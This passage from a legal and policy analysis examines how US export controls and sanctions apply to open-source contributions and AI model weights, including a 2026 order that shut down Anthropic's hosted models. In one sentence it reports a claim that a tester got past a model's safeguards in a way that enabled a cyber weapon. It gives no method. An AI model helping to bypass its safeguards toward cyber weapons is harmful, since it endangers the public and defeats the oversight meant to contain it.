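The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that supports free-software projects, made the most detailed legal criticism. In *Linux banned Russian contributors*, Sanders (2024) called the removals defensible but unnecessary. Many people had suspected that the reason for them was Executive Order 14071, which the US government had recently extended to software development. Sanders pointed out that the order stops Americans from providing certain services to people in Russia, whereas a Russian developer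 who submits a patch is the one providing something. He argued that no sanctions on Russia prevent Russians from contributing to US-based projects under the GPL, the kernel's licence. He added that rejecting good code does nothing to weaken Russia's war effort.

Sanders's argument about direction is persuasive for the patch itself, and the Foundation's guide, published the following month, largely agrees that a project can accept one. But he did not address the maintainer's reply to the patch. If technical feedback is a service, the reply provides a service from the United States to the sanctioned company, and his argument no longer helps. OFAC has not said whether ordinary code review counts as a service, and the case for the removals depends heavily on the answer.

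The Foundation published its own explanation three months after the removals. Its guide refers only to "certain open source communities" and does not mention the kernel. In it, the Foundation says it is disappointed that open source cannot operate independently of sanctions and asks governments for clear exemptions. Some developers were unimpressed. In April 2025, when a colleague on OpenBMC, a server-management firmware project, cited the guide to explain changes among its maintainers, Fertser (2025) replied in *Update on some maintainers / contributors* with sarcastic praise for the lawyers' "prompt" advice.

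Even clear advice would be hard for a small project to follow. Sanders says a project would have to read each sanction, check for later amendments, find out whether it covers a particular person, and then decide whether it covers the planned activity. He thinks almost no open-source project could manage this. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licensing, said in remarks reproduced by Slashdot that smaller companies usually ignore such regulations because they lack the resources to analyse them, and that governments usually ignore these companies because they lack the resources for enforcement. She is probably right, but a lack of resources or enforcement is not a defence under a strict-liability rule.

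### The same patch from three engineers

Suppose engineers at three foreign companies each send Fieldsync, the fictional US mapping library, the same fix for a memory bug in its map-drawing code. Each sends it through the public repository without being asked.

The first engineer's company is not on any list and has no sanctioned owner, so the maintainers can accept the patch, discuss it with her and ask her to sign a CLA. If they move the discussion to private email, any unpublished technology in it is subject to the EAR, but they will not usually need a licence if that technology is EAR99.

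The second contributor works for a company on the Entity List but not the SDN List. The maintainers can still accept the patch, ask for changes and sign a CLA, and the company can sponsor the project. They should keep the technical discussion on the public page, because a private email explaining an unpublished design could need a licence even if the design is EAR99. The main exception would be an exchange that meets the conditions of the standards rule.

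The third works for a company on the SDN List. The maintainers can read his patch, correct it themselves and merge it, since it fixes a general fault and does not specifically help his employer's products. They should not ask him how he found the bug or suggest improvements, even in public. The same limits apply if he resends the patch from a personal account. If Fieldsync requires a CLA from every contributor, the maintainers cannot take the patch from him.

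## Whether the publication exemption covers open AI models

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, and a model is "open-weight" if anyone can download its weights.

The Linux Foundation's export guide doesn't settle whether the exemption covers open-weight models, so the answer has to come from the EAR. The guide doesn't mention weights. Its introduction describes open source broadly enough to include them, counting "any other technology that groups are collaborating to build publicly", but many open-weight models come from a single company that trains them in private and then posts the result.

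### Software or technology

The EAR define software as programs, meaning instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights fit this definition badly because they are a list of numbers that a separate program reads to calculate an answer. "Technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use an item, fits better. BIS used that category when it briefly controlled weights in 2025 under the code 4E091, where E stands for technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

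Whether model weights are classed as software or technology matters only if they are unpublished, because § 734.7 covers published software and technology alike. If weights were software, they would resemble object code much more than source code, since nobody can read a model's behaviour from them. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, so a US laboratory could share unpublished weights with its foreign staff in the United States without a licence. BIS views weights as technology, however, so the laboratory could need one.

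### Licences and download forms

OpenMDW-1.1, which the Linux Foundation released in May 2026, is a permissive licence written for AI models. It lets anyone use, change and pass on the weights and accompanying material, provided the licence and original notices go with them. Weights that a developer posts for anyone to download on these terms easily meet the definition of "published".

Meta's 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models is more restrictive. A company with more than 700 million monthly users has to ask Meta for separate permission, and an acceptable-use policy forbids purposes such as developing weapons. The policy also denies people and companies based in the European Union rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

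Most of these terms probably don't stop the weights from counting as published. Section 734.7 concerns restrictions on further dissemination, and a ban on building weapons limits how recipients use the model but still lets them share copies. Llama 4's licence also requires anyone who passes on the model to include the licence. Ordinary open-source licences require the same, so if this counted as a restriction on dissemination, software such as the Linux kernel wouldn't count as published either.

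The clauses that exclude particular people are harder to assess, because they limit who may lawfully use a copy. BIS calls free apps publicly available even though their terms often forbid redistribution, which suggests that it reads the definition generously. Llama 4's weights are therefore probably published, but the regulation leaves room for doubt. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) similarly advised that many open-weight models would escape the 2025 control "depending on the terms of their license". A licence that allowed people to download a model but not to share it would be much more likely to fail the definition.

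Some developers also require people to fill in a form before downloading. If everyone who applies is approved, the form should be no more of an obstacle to the exemption than an open subscription or a paid membership. A developer that reviews each request and rejects some is not making the weights available to the public, even if it calls the model open. The form matters less if approved applicants may repost the files and someone does, because the public can then get the weights elsewhere.

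### The 2025 control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled model weights by name only once. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The rule also created ECCN 4E091, which BIS described as a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

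The entry covered closed models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to Perkins Coie, a US law firm, BIS used computation as a rough measure of a model's performance and required a licence for every destination. Later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular job, counted towards the total. The entry did not control the weights of any model that had been "published" as defined in § 734.7(a).

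BIS didn't need that exclusion, since published technology is outside the EAR whatever ECCN would otherwise apply. But the wording is good evidence that BIS thought weights could be published in the ordinary sense of § 734.7, and it is probably the closest thing to an official answer.

The control never had much practical effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it, noting that it had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that 4E091 was removed. Rozenshtein is therefore wrong that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office.

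Unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR even though the entry was deleted. They are presumably classified as EAR99 now, unless another entry describes them, so the Entity List still restricts who may receive them.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Both models were hosted, meaning that Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled while users sent in questions and received answers. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

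The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon possible. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The models were down for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus article, reports that the administration lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

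Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company without the usual public rulemaking. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two main doubts about it. The letter cited § 744.22, which concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, yet it covered all foreign nationals. It also treated access to the model as a "release" of the model, although people who use Fable never see its weights or source code. BIS has held that potential access to technology is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

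The government could reply that users can extract much of a model's knowledge by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. This comparison helps only with users in the United States, since sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, the simpler objection is that Anthropic sends them answers and keeps the model.

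Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal framework "at least facially plausible". He suggested that some answers might themselves be technology, if they contained information necessary for developing or using a controlled item such as equipment for cyberattacks. But the letter required a licence for the models as a whole rather than for particular kinds of answer. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it.

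*Harvard Law Review* also mentions § 734.7 as a possible exemption for Anthropic, on the grounds that it applies to widely disseminated software. That argument seems weak, because many people could use Fable but none of them could download its weights and pass them on.

An "is informed" letter could not restrict weights that a developer had already published, because they are not subject to the EAR. Weights are subject to the EAR until they are released, however, so BIS might try to require a licence for the upload itself. Section 734.7 exempts technology that "has been made available to the public", but it is debatable whether this covers the act of first making it available. Such an order would in effect require a licence to publish, so it would also face First Amendment objections.

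### The dispute over open weights

The guide's statement that the Foundation is "not aware of any current discussion" of bringing published technology under the EAR was already doubtful for AI models in February 2026. In 2024, members of Congress proposed the ENFORCE Act, which could effectively have prohibited US developers from releasing open-weight models, according to *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended the bill after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used a Llama model.

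The sentence is easier to defend if it refers only to ordinary software, or to a BIS plan to rewrite § 734.7 for everything it covers. But by the autumn of 2026, lawyers and policy researchers were openly debating controls on open weights, and a reader who relied on the guide would not know that.

The Linux Foundation had joined that debate itself with *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (27 July 2026), which argued that open weights let more organisations build on advanced models, increase competition and free users from dependence on one supplier. The post makes a policy argument and does not analyse the EAR.

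A week earlier, the Foundation had signed an open letter with Meta, Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA and others. In the version published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argued that American leadership in AI depends on a strong, open ecosystem and cannot rest on a single frontier model. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the original developer loses control of them (NVIDIA, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*). They opposed prohibition and asked policymakers to respond by strengthening the open ecosystem. Some signatories have a commercial interest in that outcome, most obviously NVIDIA, because people who run open models need chips.

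The Foundation's best argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models that they can run and adapt themselves. It says that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, could deal with a cyberattack only because it had open models, as closed ones were not enough. This is one incident, and it does not show how much the same models help attackers.

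The Foundation also compares open models with open-source software, where many people can find and fix flaws. The comparison is only partly convincing, because most Linux users want security fixes and install them, but someone who wants a model to help with a cyberattack has no reason to install a safer version, and the developer cannot withdraw the old one.

People who want rules for open-weight models can point to how quickly these models are catching up with closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a capability that worried the government enough to act in June could be available for download around the turn of the year, and no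 company could switch it off. Hedlin's own proposal is that the United States make developing safer open-weight models a national priority.

An article in Tech Policy Press goes further, arguing that if the government requires safety reviews of AI models, it must also ban dangerous models that fail them, including open-weight ones. The usual objection is that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The article compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. The comparison has some merit, since a law can reduce harm without stopping everyone. A ban could keep a model off the main American hosting sites and out of commercial products. But it would do much less to stop capable foreign hackers, whom the cyber argument is mostly about, unless the review took place before the weights were released.

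Export controls are a particularly awkward way to do this. An article in Just Security argues that they would force developers of open models to check who their users are, "destroying the core of open access". Under the EAR, a developer who had to approve each recipient would no longer be publishing. The R Street Institute adds that restrictions on American models help Chinese developers who offer cheaper open-weight alternatives. The June order also gave foreign companies a selling point. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to an article in Lawfare, a website on national-security law.

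*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Computing power is the obvious candidate because a laboratory needs it to produce weights. The November 2026 rule that deleted 4E091 also requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Such a control could slow the development of new models, but it would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

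### Whether weights are speech

Any US rule against publishing weights would probably end up in court. The precedent people cite is from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules that stopped him from sharing an encryption program. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, says the litigation of that period helped establish that "code is speech". It opposes export controls on language models on the same principle.

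The opposing view, set out in another Lawfare article, is that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions". BIS makes a similar distinction for encryption software. The distinction seems stronger for weights than it was for source code, because programmers read each other's code but nobody reads billions of numbers. However, researchers study weights and publish what they find, and a ban on sharing weights would make that work harder.

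In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and proposes avoiding it by including First Amendment protections in any system for licensing weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. When a US authority licenses speech, courts usually expect clear standards, prompt decisions and quick access to a judge. The June letter to Anthropic would have fared badly against those expectations, since it took effect immediately and the government did not publish its reasons.

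### Chinese models in American hands

These export controls restrict what leaves the United States, but many American worries about open weights concern imports, such as Americans downloading Chinese models. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM.

Putting a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List would not stop Americans from using its models, because the list restricts what people send to a listed company. BIS listed Zhipu, the developer of GLM, in January 2025. The company, now known as Z.ai, continued to release models, and in September 2026 Hedlin still counted GLM 5.3 among the leading open-weight models.

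A listing does affect how Americans can work with the laboratory. A maintainer of Fieldsync, the fictional mapping library, could download GLM and run it on a laptop without exporting anything. If she pasted an unpublished design into the laboratory's hosted chatbot, she would be sending technology to a listed company and could need a licence. She could also need one to send the laboratory an improved version of its weights privately, but not to post them publicly.

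Another article in Lawfare describes Entity List designations, sanctions and criminal prosecutions as tools that restrict "what goes in" to Chinese AI development. This description is right for the Entity List but too narrow for sanctions, which can prohibit dealings in both directions. If OFAC put a laboratory on the SDN List, Americans could not normally pay for its hosted service or hire it to adapt a model.

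It is less clear whether sanctions would prohibit Americans from downloading weights that the laboratory had already published, because informational materials are exempt. *Harvard Law Review* calls Fable and its answers "arguably informational materials", and a company that sued over the June order has made the same argument in court. If weights qualify, even full sanctions might not prohibit the downloads.

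Executive Order 13873, from 2019, is a more direct tool for restricting Chinese models. It addresses the risk that foreign adversaries will exploit weaknesses in the technology and communications services that Americans use. *Harvard Law Review* described it as a poor basis for the order against Anthropic because it was designed for imports, but that focus makes it better suited to Chinese models. The government would still struggle to find copies on private computers.

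China may restrict the supply of open-weight models before the United States does. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, treats the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. If that happened, foreign companies and governments that build on these models could keep the versions they had but might not get the next ones.

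The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, much as the American rules do. It also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that a new release containing restricted technology could need permission. The controls would not cover access through websites, apps and other hosted services, although the US government tried to license this kind of access in June.
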